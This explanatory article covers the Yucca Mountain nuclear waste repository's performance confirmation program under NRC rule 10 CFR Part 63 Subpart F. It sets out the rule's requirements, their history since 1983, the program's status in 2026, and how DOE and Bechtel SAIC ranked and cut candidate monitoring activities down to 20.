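# Performance confirmation at Yucca Mountain: testing a repository's safety case under 10 CFR Part 63, Subpart F

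## Yucca Mountain, its regulators and the staged license

Yucca Mountain is a line of desert ridges in southern Nevada, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas, where the United States planned to build its first permanent underground repository for high-level radioactive waste. The Department of Energy (DOE) applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2008 for permission to build it and moved to withdraw the application in 2010. No high-level waste has ever been placed there. The federal rule for the site, Part 63 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a program of tests, experiments and analyses, called performance confirmation, to check whether the information DOE used to show the repository safe was adequate. Under Subpart F of the rule, the program runs from the first studies of the site until the tunnels are permanently sealed. The rule requires this program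 because DOE had to forecast radiation doses over as much as a million years and seek approval in steps, each before much of the relevant evidence was available.

### The site and the repository

Most of the waste is spent fuel from commercial power reactors, with smaller amounts from Navy ships and nuclear weapons work. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain*, the repository would hold 70,000 metric tons, including 63,000 of commercial fuel. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reproduces the background memo for a House hearing, reports that the country already has over 99,000 tons of commercial spent fuel at 75 sites in 33 states.

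The mountain consists of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash. Some layers settled hot enough to fuse into hard "welded" tuff, and softer layers lie between them. The Department of Energy's *Yucca Mountain Repository License Application* (2008) places the repository in the unsaturated zone, the rock between the surface and the water table, where some of the pores hold air instead of water. The waste would lie at least 210 meters above the present water table, and DOE expected more than 188 meters of clearance even in a wetter future climate. This distance matters because water, the main threat to a repository of this kind, corrodes the containers, dissolves the waste and carries radionuclides (radioactive atoms) away.

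Waste would arrive by rail and truck, most of it in sealed canisters. Workers would load the canisters into metal waste packages and weld the lids shut. Each package would have an outer layer of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy. A rail vehicle would then carry the package underground to an emplacement drift, a horizontal tunnel for waste. Fuel that still gave off too much heat would first cool on outdoor concrete pads, for which DOE planned 2,500 spaces. Ventilation would cool the drifts until the repository closed. Before closing it, DOE would place titanium drip shields over the packages to keep off dripping water and falling rock.

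### The three barriers

*Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, defines a barrier as any material, structure or feature that prevents or substantially reduces the movement of water or radionuclides, or the release of radionuclides from the waste. DOE claimed three barriers, stacked one above another.

The upper natural barrier is the ground surface, the soil and the unsaturated rock above the drifts. It is meant to keep water away from the waste. The Department of Energy used average precipitation of roughly 130 to 485 millimeters a year across present and projected climates, and found that evaporation, plants and runoff typically remove more than 90 percent of it before it can sink in. The remaining water is the first quantity in the safety case, and it varies more than fortyfold, from less than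 2 to about 83 millimeters a year, with the largest values in cooler, wetter future climates.

The engineered barrier system consists of the drifts, the drip shields, the waste packages and the waste inside them. It has to keep water off the waste while the metal lasts and slow the release of radionuclides afterward.

The unsaturated rock below the drifts and the aquifer beneath it make up the lower natural barrier. Radionuclides that escape the drifts must pass through both to reach anyone, and many stick to minerals or decay on the way. The groundwater flows mainly south, toward the farming community of Amargosa Valley, where just over 1,400 people live about 18 miles from the mountain, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026). Nevada has fought the project for decades and bases its case on the same geology,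 arguing that the porous volcanic rock and an aquifer that drains into farmland are reasons to reject the site.

### Who sets the limits, who licenses and who builds

Congress divided the work among three agencies in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation standard. The NRC writes the regulations that put the standard into effect and decides whether to grant a license. DOE finds the site, applies for the license, and builds and operates the repository. In 1987 Congress told DOE to study only Yucca Mountain.

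The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001) describes how the Energy Policy Act of 1992 then set the form of the standard. The act required the agencies to limit the dose to an individual, in line with recommendations from the National Academy of Sciences, and required the NRC to match its own requirements to EPA's. EPA's first standard applied for 10,000 years. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2004 because the Academy had recommended a far longer period, on the order of a million years. EPA responded with a second limit for the later period, and the NRC added it to Part 63 in 2009.

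Section 63.311 of the rule now caps the projected dose at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, and at 100 millirem a year from then until one million years after disposal. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose; natural sources give an average American about 300 a year. The limits apply to a hypothetical "reasonably maximally exposed individual", an adult who lives above the most contaminated part of the groundwater, eats and lives as people in the surrounding community do, and uses a specified amount of well water. Separate requirements cover groundwater contamination and the chance that someone accidentally drills into the repository.

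### How rainfall becomes a projected dose

To compare a mountain with a limit in millirem, DOE needed a performance assessment, a computer model that projects doses after closure. DOE's version was the total system performance assessment. It links many smaller models, each of which takes its input from the ones before. The chapter list of the third volume of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes*, the staff's review of the application, follows much the same chain:

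1. A climate model supplies rainfall, and an infiltration model works out how much of it sinks below the reach of roots and evaporation.
2. A flow model moves that water down through fractures and pores. At the depth of the drifts, some of it seeps into the tunnels, while the rest flows around them.
3. Models of heat and chemistry estimate how hot, damp and salty the surfaces of the drip shields and waste packages become.
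4. Corrosion models calculate when the metal fails. Others add damage from earthquakes, falling rock and rising magma.
5. Once water can get in, release models estimate how fast the waste dissolves and how much of each radionuclide the water can hold.
6. Transport models carry the radionuclides down to the water table and along the aquifer, with allowance for decay and for what the rock retains.
7. A final model turns the concentration in well water into a yearly dose to the exposed individual, through drinking, food and other routes.

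Many of the inputs are uncertain, so DOE gave them ranges of values and ran the chain many times with different draws from those ranges. It also had to consider different futures. The rule requires the assessment to identify the features, events and processes that might affect the repository, and to weight their consequences by probability. Events with less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a year may be left out. In simplified form, the projected dose in year *t* is

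D(t) = p₁D₁(t) + p₂D₂(t) + … + pₙDₙ(t),

where each p is the probability of one future and each D is the average dose in that future over all the draws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a volcanic eruption has one chance in 10,000 of having occurred by a given year and would cause a dose of 1,000 millirem in that year. It adds 0.1 millirem to the total. The NRC compares the mean projected dose with the limit.

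Averaging of this kind accounts for uncertainty that the modelers know about, but it does not correct an error common to all the runs, such as the omission of a corrosion process.

No one can check the answer by waiting, either, because the limits apply over 10,000 and one million years, while DOE assumed for planning purposes that the repository would stay open for 100. The exposed individual is also hypothetical. Instruments near the site should detect no release during those 100 years whether the packages will fail in year 3,000 or year 300,000, so a clean reading at the well would give the regulator almost no evidence about which forecast is right.

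Under section 63.304, the NRC requires a "reasonable expectation" of long-term safety rather than absolute proof, which is impossible to attain. DOE may not, however, leave out an important parameter merely because it is hard to quantify. Section 63.101 adds that the assessment should cover the full range of defensible values, not only the extremes, and it lets the Commission supplement the numbers with judgment, for example about how diverse the barriers are. DOE must also support its models with a suitable mix of field tests, laboratory tests, monitoring data and natural analogs, which are places where similar processes have run for a very long time. Performance confirmation relies on being able to test individual steps in the safety case even though the long-term outcome cannot be tested.

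### The stages of the license

DOE does not need a license for the first stage, site characterization, in which it explores the rock and measures its properties. It must do enough of this work to support a license application, and must limit, as far as practical, any harm its drilling and digging cause to the site's long-term performance. NRC staff may watch the tests, and DOE reports to them at least every six months. The NRC's comments during this stage do not commit it to any later decision. By the end of the stage, DOE had data from boreholes, laboratory experiments and a five-mile exploratory tunnel, where it had heated the rock to see how the rock and the water in it would respond. On that basis, the Secretary of Energy judged the site suitable in 2002, and Congress endorsed the choice.

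DOE must next obtain construction authorization before it can start building the repository. Its application must include the performance assessment, an account of the barriers and a description of the performance confirmation program, and must be as complete as the information reasonably available allows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Construction authorization*, section 63.31 of the rule, requires the Commission to find "reasonable assurance" that DOE can receive and hold the waste without unreasonable risk to the public, and "reasonable expectation" that it can dispose of the waste without such risk. The different wording reflects the fact that engineers have long experience of handling spent fuel at the surface but none of a sealed repository after 10,000 years. At this stage DOE has no emplacement drifts or buried packages to observe, so the case for disposal rests on site characterization,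 laboratory work and the model.

Opponents can contest that case in a hearing before administrative judges, and the hearing must end before the Commission decides. At Yucca Mountain the judges admitted about 300 objections, and the project never got past this stage.

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had authorized construction, DOE would still have needed a license to receive and possess waste before bringing in the first shipment. Section 63.32, *Conditions of construction authorization*, bars that license until DOE has updated its application and the Commission has made new findings. These include findings that DOE has substantially completed the facilities it needs to begin operating, in conformity with the application, and that operation will pose no unreasonable risk. The Commission expected a technical review and hearing much like the first. The evidence would be better, because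 excavation exposes rock that DOE had known only from boreholes and exploratory tunnels. The update must report the geologic, hydrologic and materials data obtained during construction, how closely the structures match the design, and the results of research to confirm the models and parameter values.

During operation DOE would fill some drifts while still excavating others. It would have to stay within the license, and section 63.46, *Particular activities requiring license amendment*, lists steps that need new approval, including substantial changes to the design or operating procedures, the destruction of required records, and closure itself. DOE could observe real waste packages in the drifts for the first time, but ventilation would keep the drifts cooler and drier than they would be after closure, so the observations would not fully represent later conditions. DOE would still be able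 to remove the waste, and the rule requires it to preserve that ability.

Permanent closure, the sealing of shafts, ramps and boreholes, needs a license amendment. For that amendment, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires DOE to submit an updated assessment of how the repository will perform after closure, including the relevant performance confirmation data. Under the schedule in the performance confirmation chapter of DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository License Application* (2008), the update could draw on up to a century of measurements, and it is the last point at which evidence from inside the drifts can change the decision without great expense.

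The final stage is termination of the license, after DOE has sealed the repository and cleared the surface buildings. Under section 63.52, *Termination of license*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find, among other things, that DOE disposed of the waste according to its approved plan and left the site in the state it had planned. Both findings concern whether DOE followed its plans, not whether the dose forecast was right, which will remain unknown for thousands of years.

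### Status in late 2026

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Yucca Mountain is still the only site that federal law authorizes as a candidate for permanent disposal, though it has no funding. The licensing hearing has been suspended since September 30, 2011. DOE has taken no step to resume it, according to the memo reproduced by Hill Heat, and is instead negotiating with six other states over fuel-cycle "campuses" that could include waste disposal. In August, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that Nevada's two senators were introducing a bill to rule the site out permanently.

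## What Subpart F requires, clause by clause

The Yucca Mountain project has stopped, but the testing rule is still in the regulations. NRC's *§ 63.74 Tests* requires DOE to perform the tests that the NRC considers necessary, or to let the NRC perform them, and these must include a performance confirmation program. Subpart F describes that program in four sections totaling fewer than 1,000 words. The current text, in eCFR's *Performance Confirmation Program*, does not specify how many waste packages to monitor or how often to take measurements, and it does not define a "significant" difference.

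### General requirements: section 63.131

Paragraph (a) requires the program to provide data that indicate, "where practicable", whether the underground conditions DOE encounters, and any changes in them during construction and waste emplacement, stay within the limits assumed in the licensing review. The data must also indicate whether natural and engineered components work as "intended and anticipated". For example, DOE's performance assessment uses a range of values for the water that seeps into the tunnels. If DOE measured more seepage than that range includes, part of the basis for the license would be in doubt.

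Under paragraph (b), the program must have started during site characterization and must continue until permanent closure. The early start matters because digging alters the rock. Air in a new tunnel dries the surrounding tuff, so its original moisture cannot be measured afterward. Paragraph (d) therefore requires DOE to gather baseline information on conditions that its activities may change, and then to monitor and analyze changes from the baseline that could affect the repository's performance.

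The methods listed in paragraph (c) are monitoring and experiments in place underground, along with laboratory and field tests. Paragraph (d) also forbids the program from impairing the repository's ability to meet its performance objectives. This constrains underground monitoring, since instruments need boreholes and cable runs, and a poorly sealed borehole could give water a path toward the waste.

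### Rock, engineered components and waste packages: sections 63.132 to 63.134

Section 63.132 requires DOE to run a continuing program of geologic mapping, measurement and testing throughout construction and operation, and to compare the conditions it finds with its design assumptions. The performance confirmation plan must name the specific parameters DOE will measure, including interactions between the repository's natural and engineered parts, such as the effect of hot waste packages on water in the nearby rock. DOE must report significant differences from its design assumptions to the Commission. Until closure, it must also monitor the thermomechanical response of the underground facility, or how the rock around the tunnels expands, shifts and cracks as it heats.

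Section 63.133 requires DOE to test engineered components, such as borehole and shaft seals, drip shields and backfill (material packed into the tunnels), during the early stages of construction. DOE must also study how heat from the waste packages affects these components, the rock and the water together. It may not begin full-scale sealing of boreholes, shafts and ramps until it has tested how well the seals work. If the design includes backfill, DOE must test its methods of placing and compacting the material before permanent backfilling begins. Early testing is most valuable for the parts that DOE would install last. It planned to install the drip shields shortly before closure, perhaps a century after construction began, when a newly discovered defect would be difficult to correct.

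Section 63.134 requires DOE to monitor waste packages that are representative of those it will place underground, in an environment representative of conditions there. DOE must also run laboratory experiments on the packages' internal condition, which instruments outside a welded container cannot easily measure.

A package in a ventilated drift would satisfy the environmental requirement but provide little evidence about corrosion in hot, humid air after the fans stop. The heat tests in section 63.133 could reproduce those later conditions. But under that section the tests would begin early in construction, before DOE had a license to bring in waste, so DOE would have to start them with heaters or other substitutes.

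### Firm duties and qualified ones

Many of the duties in Subpart F are unconditional. DOE must start and end the program when the rule specifies, avoid harming the repository, take baseline measurements, map and monitor the rock, compare the results with the design, and test seals before full-scale sealing. Six other duties carry a qualifying phrase.

| Qualified duty | Wording | What remains firm |
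|---|---|---|
| Provide data on conditions and barriers, 63.131(a) | "where practicable" | DOE must monitor subsurface conditions during construction and operation, 63.132 |
| Use several kinds of test, 63.131(c) | "as may be appropriate" | The tests DOE chooses must supply the data required by 63.131(a) |
| Begin design testing, 63.133(b) | "as early as practicable" | The testing belongs to the early or developmental stages of construction |
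| Monitor packages in a representative environment, 63.134(b) | "consistent with safe operation" | The packages themselves must be representative |
| Reproduce the underground environment in the laboratory, 63.134(c) | "to the extent practical" | DOE must carry out the laboratory experiments |
| Keep monitoring waste packages, 63.134(d) | "as long as practical" | The program as a whole continues until closure, 63.131(b) |

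The phrase "where practicable" matters most, because it limits the central duty. Some limit is unavoidable, since the rock below the drifts serves to slow escaping radionuclides and DOE cannot observe this while the waste packages are intact. DOE must still run a program, and section 63.132 unconditionally requires it to monitor the rock. But the phrase allows DOE to argue that a particular measurement is too difficult, and Subpart F has no test for settling the argument. *The Yucca Mountain Performance Confirmation Program* (Henning, Hansen and Barr, 2007) shows that DOE and project staff kept the qualification in their own account of the program's aims. The safeguard is the license review, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission committed to evaluating whether the program was adequate.

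"As may be appropriate" gives DOE less discretion. The phrase refers to what is appropriate for providing the required data, so DOE could omit a field experiment if laboratory tests answered the same question. DOE could not leave the question unanswered merely because the experiment was expensive.

The phrase "as long as practical" could have larger consequences. DOE must monitor the heated rock until closure, however difficult that becomes, but it could stop monitoring the waste packages sooner if continuing became impractical. That would probably happen at some point over a century, because sensors in a hot, radioactive drift are likely to fail and hard to replace. If DOE stopped monitoring the packages in year 40, the rest of the program would continue without direct observations of a barrier that has to last for thousands of years.

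Even the firm duties end at permanent closure, when the period covered by the long-term dose limits begins. The Commission tied the program to retrieval, the removal of waste that proves unsafe where it is. In 1981 it proposed that DOE preserve the option of retrieval for 110 years, and after public comment it settled on 50 years from the first emplacement. It reasoned that by then emplacement and performance confirmation would probably have resolved the significant technical uncertainties. The Commission said the 50 years could change in light of the program's results, and DOE may design for a longer period. Under this timetable, DOE gets the evidence while it can still act on it. After closure, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted in 1999, the Energy Policy Act of 1992 requires DOE to continue overseeing the site to prevent activities that could breach the barriers or increase people's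 exposure. This duty doesn't require DOE to keep testing the forecast.

### The 1983 text and the 2001 revision

The Commission introduced performance confirmation before it wrote the Yucca Mountain rule, in the June 1983 technical criteria of Part 60, its general rule for geologic repositories. NRC's *§ 60.137 General requirements for performance confirmation* requires a repository design that allows for a performance confirmation program, and section 63.111 of Part 63 has a similar requirement. Section 63.131 matches section 60.140, in NRC's *Performance Confirmation Program*, almost word for word.

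Section 63.131 makes one substantial omission, the requirement in section 60.140 for "an established plan for feedback and analysis of data, and implementation of appropriate action". Section 63.132(d) covers part of this by requiring DOE to compare its results with the design, decide whether changes are needed and report to the Commission, but Subpart F no longer requires DOE to plan its response before the data come in. The Commission's 2001 list of changes from its proposed rule does not mention this requirement, which suggests that the 1999 proposal had already left it out.

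A smaller change could cause confusion. The 1983 text covers components required for operation "or" designed as barriers after closure, while the current text replaces "or" with "and". Read literally, this would limit the program to components that do both. The Commission cannot have intended that, because its 2001 explanation includes the ability to retrieve waste, which is an operational matter.

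The Commission wrote a separate rule for Yucca Mountain because Congress had called for a standard based on the dose to an individual. The earlier rule, Part 60, set numerical limits for separate parts of a repository. Part 63 has no such limits, which the National Academy of Sciences had advised against because they might lead to a worse overall design. Some commenters objected that the new rule relied too heavily on a single computer model of the whole system. The Commission replied that performance confirmation would partly address this by checking assumptions about individual barriers. Performance confirmation therefore had a larger role in 2001 than in 1983, although the wording of its requirements had barely changed.

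DOE argued for a narrower program, in which the general requirements would focus on verifying the performance assessment, so that both agencies could concentrate on the parameters that contribute most to the repository's performance and to the uncertainty about it. The Commission declined because it had to make findings on every performance objective, including operational ones, and wanted the program to test the assumptions behind all of them. An assessment of doses after closure would not show, for instance, whether the tunnels were staying stable enough for DOE to retrieve the waste. The Commission revised the rule's definition of performance confirmation to make this wider scope clear.

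The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, went further and recommended deleting sections 63.132 to 63.134 altogether. It considered them unnecessary and thought that they removed flexibility that section 63.131 already provided. The Commission kept the sections but agreed that its draft was too prescriptive, and it accepted several changes that DOE had proposed:

- The draft of section 63.132 contained a minimum list of measurements. The final rule leaves DOE to identify the parameters in its plan, subject to NRC review.
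- The draft of section 63.133 confined design testing to tests in place underground. The final rule also allows tests in laboratories and elsewhere.
- The backfill test applies only if the design includes backfill.

The Commission dropped the list because the repository design was still changing. A fixed list might later turn out to omit something important or include measurements with no technical justification.

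Another commenter pointed out that section 63.134 gave no objectives or criteria for testing waste packages and could lead to a very large and costly full-scale program. The Commission acknowledged the need to restrain costs but left it to DOE to design a focused program. It had considered prescribing the details and limits itself but decided against this to avoid restricting DOE's choice of test methods. It still required the monitoring because claims about the package materials' long-term performance rested on short experiments.

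This was a sensible choice for a first-of-a-kind facility whose design was unsettled, but it left many of the hard decisions to the license review. Section 63.134 does not specify whether DOE must monitor five packages or fifty, so DOE has to propose a number and the NRC has to judge whether it is enough.

At EPA's request, the Commission also required that the assessment updated before closure include performance confirmation data. It redefined retrieval as permanent removal, so DOE could take a package out of a drift for testing and put it back without this counting as retrieval.

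### Confirmation, research and surveillance

Some of DOE's testing at the repository would fall outside Subpart F. If safety questions are still open when DOE applies for a license, section 63.21(c)(16) requires the application to describe the research that will resolve them and to give a schedule. Performance confirmation, by contrast, starts from answers the NRC has already accepted. Its purpose, according to the Commission, is to confirm the "assumptions, data, and analyses" behind the findings that allowed construction and emplacement.

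When NRC (2003) sorted more than 900 public comments on the Yucca Mountain Review Plan, the guide for its staff's review of the application, it treated research to resolve safety issues and performance confirmation as separate topics. If the two were interchangeable, DOE could put off gathering evidence it needed for the license by promising to confirm the point later.

Routine surveillance has a different purpose, which is to keep equipment in working order and operations within their limits. Section 63.74 mentions tests of radiation instruments and waste-handling equipment separately from the performance confirmation program. Monitoring for radioactive releases during operations is also outside the program. When EPA commented that the 1999 draft lacked requirements for such monitoring, the Commission pointed to sections 63.111 and 63.112, which govern safety before closure. Section 63.132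 also uses the word "surveillance", but for checking geotechnical and design parameters.

The ventilation system illustrates the difference between surveillance, performance confirmation and research. Checking that a fan delivers its rated airflow is surveillance. Measuring the temperature of the rock beside the drift and comparing it with the predicted value is performance confirmation. If DOE had applied for its license without knowing whether a new fan design could survive the heat, finding out would be research. One sensor might supply data for all three purposes, so DOE has to keep track of which purpose each measurement serves.

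### The text in late 2026

All four sections were still in force on August 5, 2026, according to the eCFR. The NRC was by then rewriting much of its rulebook under President Trump's Executive Order 14300, which ordered a reform of the agency. The Health Physics Society, a body of radiation protection specialists, listed 14 of the planned rules and the parts of the regulations each would affect (HPS, 2026). The list includes neither Part 60 nor Part 63, but it does not cover every rule under the order. A fuller tracker, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated September 1, lists no rule with a title about geologic repositories.

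The most closely related proposal, which NRC (2026) announced in June, covers the disposal of low-level waste and "Greater-Than-Class-C" waste, a more radioactive category that has no disposal route yet. Other rules could affect a repository indirectly. The planned revision of the radiation protection framework, with a final rule due in February 2027, would amend Part 20, which also applies to workers at Yucca Mountain. It would not change the duties in Subpart F.

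A separate order, Executive Order 14270, directed the NRC to attach expiry dates to certain regulations, which led to small amendments of both repository rules, Parts 60 and 63. In those parts, NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) selected only sections 60.5 and 63.5, under which only written interpretations of the rules by the General Counsel bind the Commission. Those sections will lapse on January 8, 2027, unless the NRC extends them. The order exempted permitting systems authorized by statute, and the NRC took this to include requirements for license holders and applicants, a description that fits Subpart F. NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) confirmed that the amendments took effect on January 8, 2026, except for an unrelated provision on aircraft impacts.

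In February 2026, the NRC also dropped two planned additions to the repository rules, citing its changed priorities under Executive Order 14300, as Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reported. Earlier that month, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) still listed a security and material accounting rule for 2043 and a fitness-for-duty rule for repository workers for 2044, but noted that the agency had marked both for discontinuation. Neither rule dealt with performance confirmation.

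## Choosing what to measure

Subpart F leaves the choice of parameters to DOE. In 2002 the project's scientists listed about 360 possible "activities", far more than any program could carry out. Each activity combined a parameter with a way of measuring it. For example, the temperature and humidity around the waste packages accounted for two activities, because DOE could measure them with sensors in the air of the drift or with a remotely operated vehicle that took readings on the metal itself. By November 2004 the project had reduced the list to 20 by scoring the activities, then cutting and merging them over several rounds.

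### The plan of 2000 and EPRI's response

DOE had a plan well before it had this list. The first version dates from September 1997 and an extensive revision from March 2000, according to the change history in the *Performance Confirmation Plan* (2004) by Bechtel SAIC, DOE's main contractor. The May 2000 version, Yucca Mountain Project's *Performance Confirmation Plan*, started from the "principal factors" in DOE's safety strategy, a list derived from performance assessment. A factor qualified for measurement if it was important to safety, measurable and predictable, and relevant to the program, meaning that construction or waste would affect it or that it would change over time. DOE then added tests required by regulations or needed for its models.

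The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research organization of the US electric utilities, reviewed this approach the same year. Its *Performance Confirmation for the Candidate Yucca Mountain Repository* (2000) recommends sorting candidate parameters by how strongly they affect long-term performance and how uncertain they are. Parameters that are both influential and uncertain should get most of the money. DOE could include influential but well-understood parameters and cut them first if funds ran short. Parameters with little influence would normally be left out, however poorly DOE understood them. EPRI therefore doubted that DOE needed its relevance test, since a parameter that construction changes isn't worth measuring if it has no effect on long-term performance.

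EPRI applied the same reasoning to DOE's proposal to inspect waste packages in all the emplacement drifts periodically with remotely operated vehicles. It expected these inspections to find nothing wrong, and argued that this result would add little confidence in the long-term forecast, so a statistical sample would be enough. It conceded that public concern might lead DOE to check every package anyway. EPRI was more enthusiastic about mapping the rock, because DOE could observe every drift and directly compare what it saw with the geology assumed in the models. EPRI also thought the draft of Subpart F prescribed too much, including measurements that would reveal little about long-term performance.

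EPRI was right that a clean inspection in year 20 is weak evidence about year 10,000, but a leak that year would be strong evidence that the corrosion forecast was wrong. At a July 2003 workshop recorded in NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste*, consultant Chris Whipple similarly argued that one might call the whole program essentially meaningless if DOE did not check for radionuclides in the ventilation air, where an early leak would show up. The value of a measurement depends partly on how DOE would respond to a surprising result, which a ranking by sensitivity and uncertainty reflects only indirectly.

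### Three criteria and the managers' weights

In July 2003 Bechtel SAIC completely rewrote the plan to fit the final rule. It replaced the principal factors with nine barriers, four natural and five engineered, and chose the activities by multi-attribute utility analysis, a method for comparing options when several goals matter at once. LeCain, Snell and colleagues (2006), in *Development of the Performance Confirmation Program at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, describe the one-day workshop at which about 25 managers and scientists agreed on three technical criteria:

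- **Sensitivity:** how much the performance of a barrier, and of the whole repository, depends on the parameter.
- **Confidence:** how well the project already knows the parameter. Low confidence raises the score.
- **Accuracy:** how well the proposed test would measure the parameter.

Groups of specialists then listed 237 parameters and 360 activities, which discussion and merging reduced to 204 and 287. From October to December 2002, the specialists answered a detailed questionnaire about each activity in their field. As a check, a small core team also scored every activity in all the fields. Where the two utility scores differed by more than 10 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the groups discussed the difference. A senior manager settled the few remaining cases.

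The specialists judged how well each activity met the criteria, and managers decided how much each criterion should count. NRC's record of the workshop includes one question put to the managers, about whether a test would capture how a parameter varies from place to place. The five possible answers ranged from measurements at all relevant locations to measurements at a single, possibly unrepresentative one. Eight participants gave each answer a weight. Their rankings were highly consistent, and the analysts used the averages. Managers also weighted the nine barriers, drawing on earlier risk calculations.

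To get a utility score, the analysts estimated what perfect information about a parameter would be worth and scaled that value by the accuracy of the test. Among the candidates, hydraulic tests of fault zones in the saturated zone, the rock below the water table, scored 510, while tests of how water moves through the invert, the crushed-rock floor of the drifts, scored 1.7. The fault tests scored higher because the specialists considered the saturated zone highly sensitive to the fault properties and expected the tests to capture variation between locations well. They had low confidence that the invert tests would do so, and they expected the invert to change over time in ways the tests would miss. Their confidence in the existing values was moderate to high for both, so it did not explain the gap.

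Analysts estimated costs separately. The fault tests would cost about $750,000 to run and the invert tests about $300,000, so the fault tests provided roughly 120 times as much utility per dollar. Some large costs, such as developing the remotely operated vehicle, were shared by many activities and did not fit into this comparison.

### A small example

The following numbers are invented, and the formula is simpler than the project's:

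utility = (w₁ × sensitivity + w₂ × doubt) × accuracy

Sensitivity and doubt (the opposite of confidence) both run from 0 to 10, and accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The managers choose the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1.

| Candidate | Sensitivity | Doubt | Accuracy | Utility if w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 0.2 | Utility if w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion of metal samples | 9 | 4 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
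| Seepage into a closed-off tunnel | 6 | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Retention of neptunium in the aquifer | 3 | 9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

With the first pair of weights, corrosion ranks first and neptunium last. If the managers give more weight to filling gaps in knowledge, as in the final column, the order reverses, even though the specialists' judgments stay the same.

Cost can change the order again. Suppose the three tests cost $2 million, $1 million and $3 million respectively. Seepage then has the highest utility per dollar under both sets of weights, although it doesn't have the highest utility under either. This is why it matters who sets the weights. At Yucca Mountain, the managers of the performance assessment set them.

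### From 287 candidates to 20 activities

The analysts assembled 11 portfolios of activities, each a complete program, because choosing activities by score alone would have ignored overlaps and shared equipment and could have missed a requirement of Subpart F. One portfolio contained the cheapest set of activities that addressed the rule, and another contained every activity with a positive benefit. Three used different cutoffs for utility per dollar. Others concentrated on testing explicit hypotheses about the barriers, on work away from the repository, or on the thermally accelerated drift, a planned test tunnel in which real waste packages would heat the rock without the usual ventilation.

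After a detailed evaluation of six portfolios, Bechtel SAIC's Manager of Projects and senior advisers chose one of the cost-effectiveness portfolios as a starting point. It contained 99 activities and captured 82 percent of the total potential utility. Senior managers removed 26 activities that they thought belonged in other testing programs, merged three into others and added two, which left 72. They kept the fault tests, with a wider scope, and left out the invert tests because the portfolio already covered that barrier adequately.

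Bechtel SAIC describes harder cuts that began in the fall of 2003. For each activity, managers and technical staff asked whether it was still important, whether its benefit justified its cost, whether another activity already covered its purpose, and whether it was really a model improvement or a routine specification. In April 2004 the company rewrote the plan around what it considered necessary and sufficient for the license application. It rewrote the plan again in August to answer comments from a review that had rejected an earlier submission, and in November issued the version with the 20 activities below. By then it had also regrouped the nine barriers into the three described earlier.

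The starting portfolio came from a ranking by utility per dollar, and the later cuts included an explicit test of cost against benefit. This is hard to reconcile with Bechtel SAIC's description of cost as a minor consideration.

In the table, "closure" means no later than permanent closure, because DOE could end a test once it stopped producing useful information. "Retrieval" marks activities that also help show whether DOE could still remove the waste.

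| Activity | Barrier or purpose | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation monitoring | Upper natural | Site characterization | Closure |
| Seepage monitoring | Upper natural | Site characterization | Closure |
| Subsurface water and rock testing | Upper and lower natural | Site characterization | Closure |
| Unsaturated zone testing | Upper and lower natural | Site characterization | Closure |
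| Saturated zone monitoring | Lower natural | Site characterization | Closure |
| Saturated zone fault hydrology testing | Lower natural | Construction or operation | Closure |
| Saturated zone alluvium testing | Lower natural | Site characterization | Closure |
| Drift inspection | Engineered; retrieval | Construction or operation | Closure |
| Thermally accelerated drift: nearby rock | Upper and lower natural | Operation | Closure |
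| Dust buildup monitoring | Engineered | Construction or operation | Closure |
| Thermally accelerated drift: environment inside | Engineered | Operation | Closure |
| Subsurface mapping | Upper and lower natural | Site characterization | End of excavation |
| Seismicity monitoring | Earthquakes; retrieval | Site characterization | Closure |
| Construction effects monitoring | Upper natural; retrieval | Site characterization | Before waste emplacement |
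| Thermally accelerated drift: shape and stability | Engineered; retrieval | Operation | Closure |
| Seal and backfill testing | Engineered and upper natural | Early construction | Before full-scale sealing |
| Waste package monitoring | Engineered | Operation | As long as practical |
| Corrosion testing | Engineered | Site characterization | As long as practical |
| Corrosion testing of samples from the thermally accelerated drift | Engineered | Operation | As long as practical |
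| Waste form testing | Engineered | Site characterization | As long as practical |

The most surprising gap in the final list is that none of its 20 activities is devoted to volcanic risk. In 2003, volcanic activity was the largest contributor to DOE's probability-weighted projected dose, and 13 of the 72 activities dealt with it. The November 2004 plan mentions drilling to learn the number and age of nearby volcanic centers, but lists it among the tests that DOE may choose to do outside performance confirmation. The final list therefore reflected both the risk ranking and management decisions about which program should pay for and control a test.

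### The later reviews

The project scored the candidate activities before it finished the performance assessment for the license application, so it later had to check whether the selected activities still matched the assessment. The Department of Energy dates the first check to 2005, although the November 2004 plan already reports one with the same outcome. Reviewers interviewed performance assessment staff and compared the 20 activities with the newer model. They found that 17 were directly relevant to performance after closure. The other three (drift inspection, construction effects monitoring, and monitoring of the heated drift's shape and stability) mainly concerned retrieval.

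The first review also found a weakness in the volcanic scenario, in which magma enters the drifts. It was unclear whether the planned tests covered how radionuclides would dissolve, diffuse and stick to materials inside a damaged package. Bechtel SAIC changed the scope of waste form testing to cover these processes, without adding a new activity.

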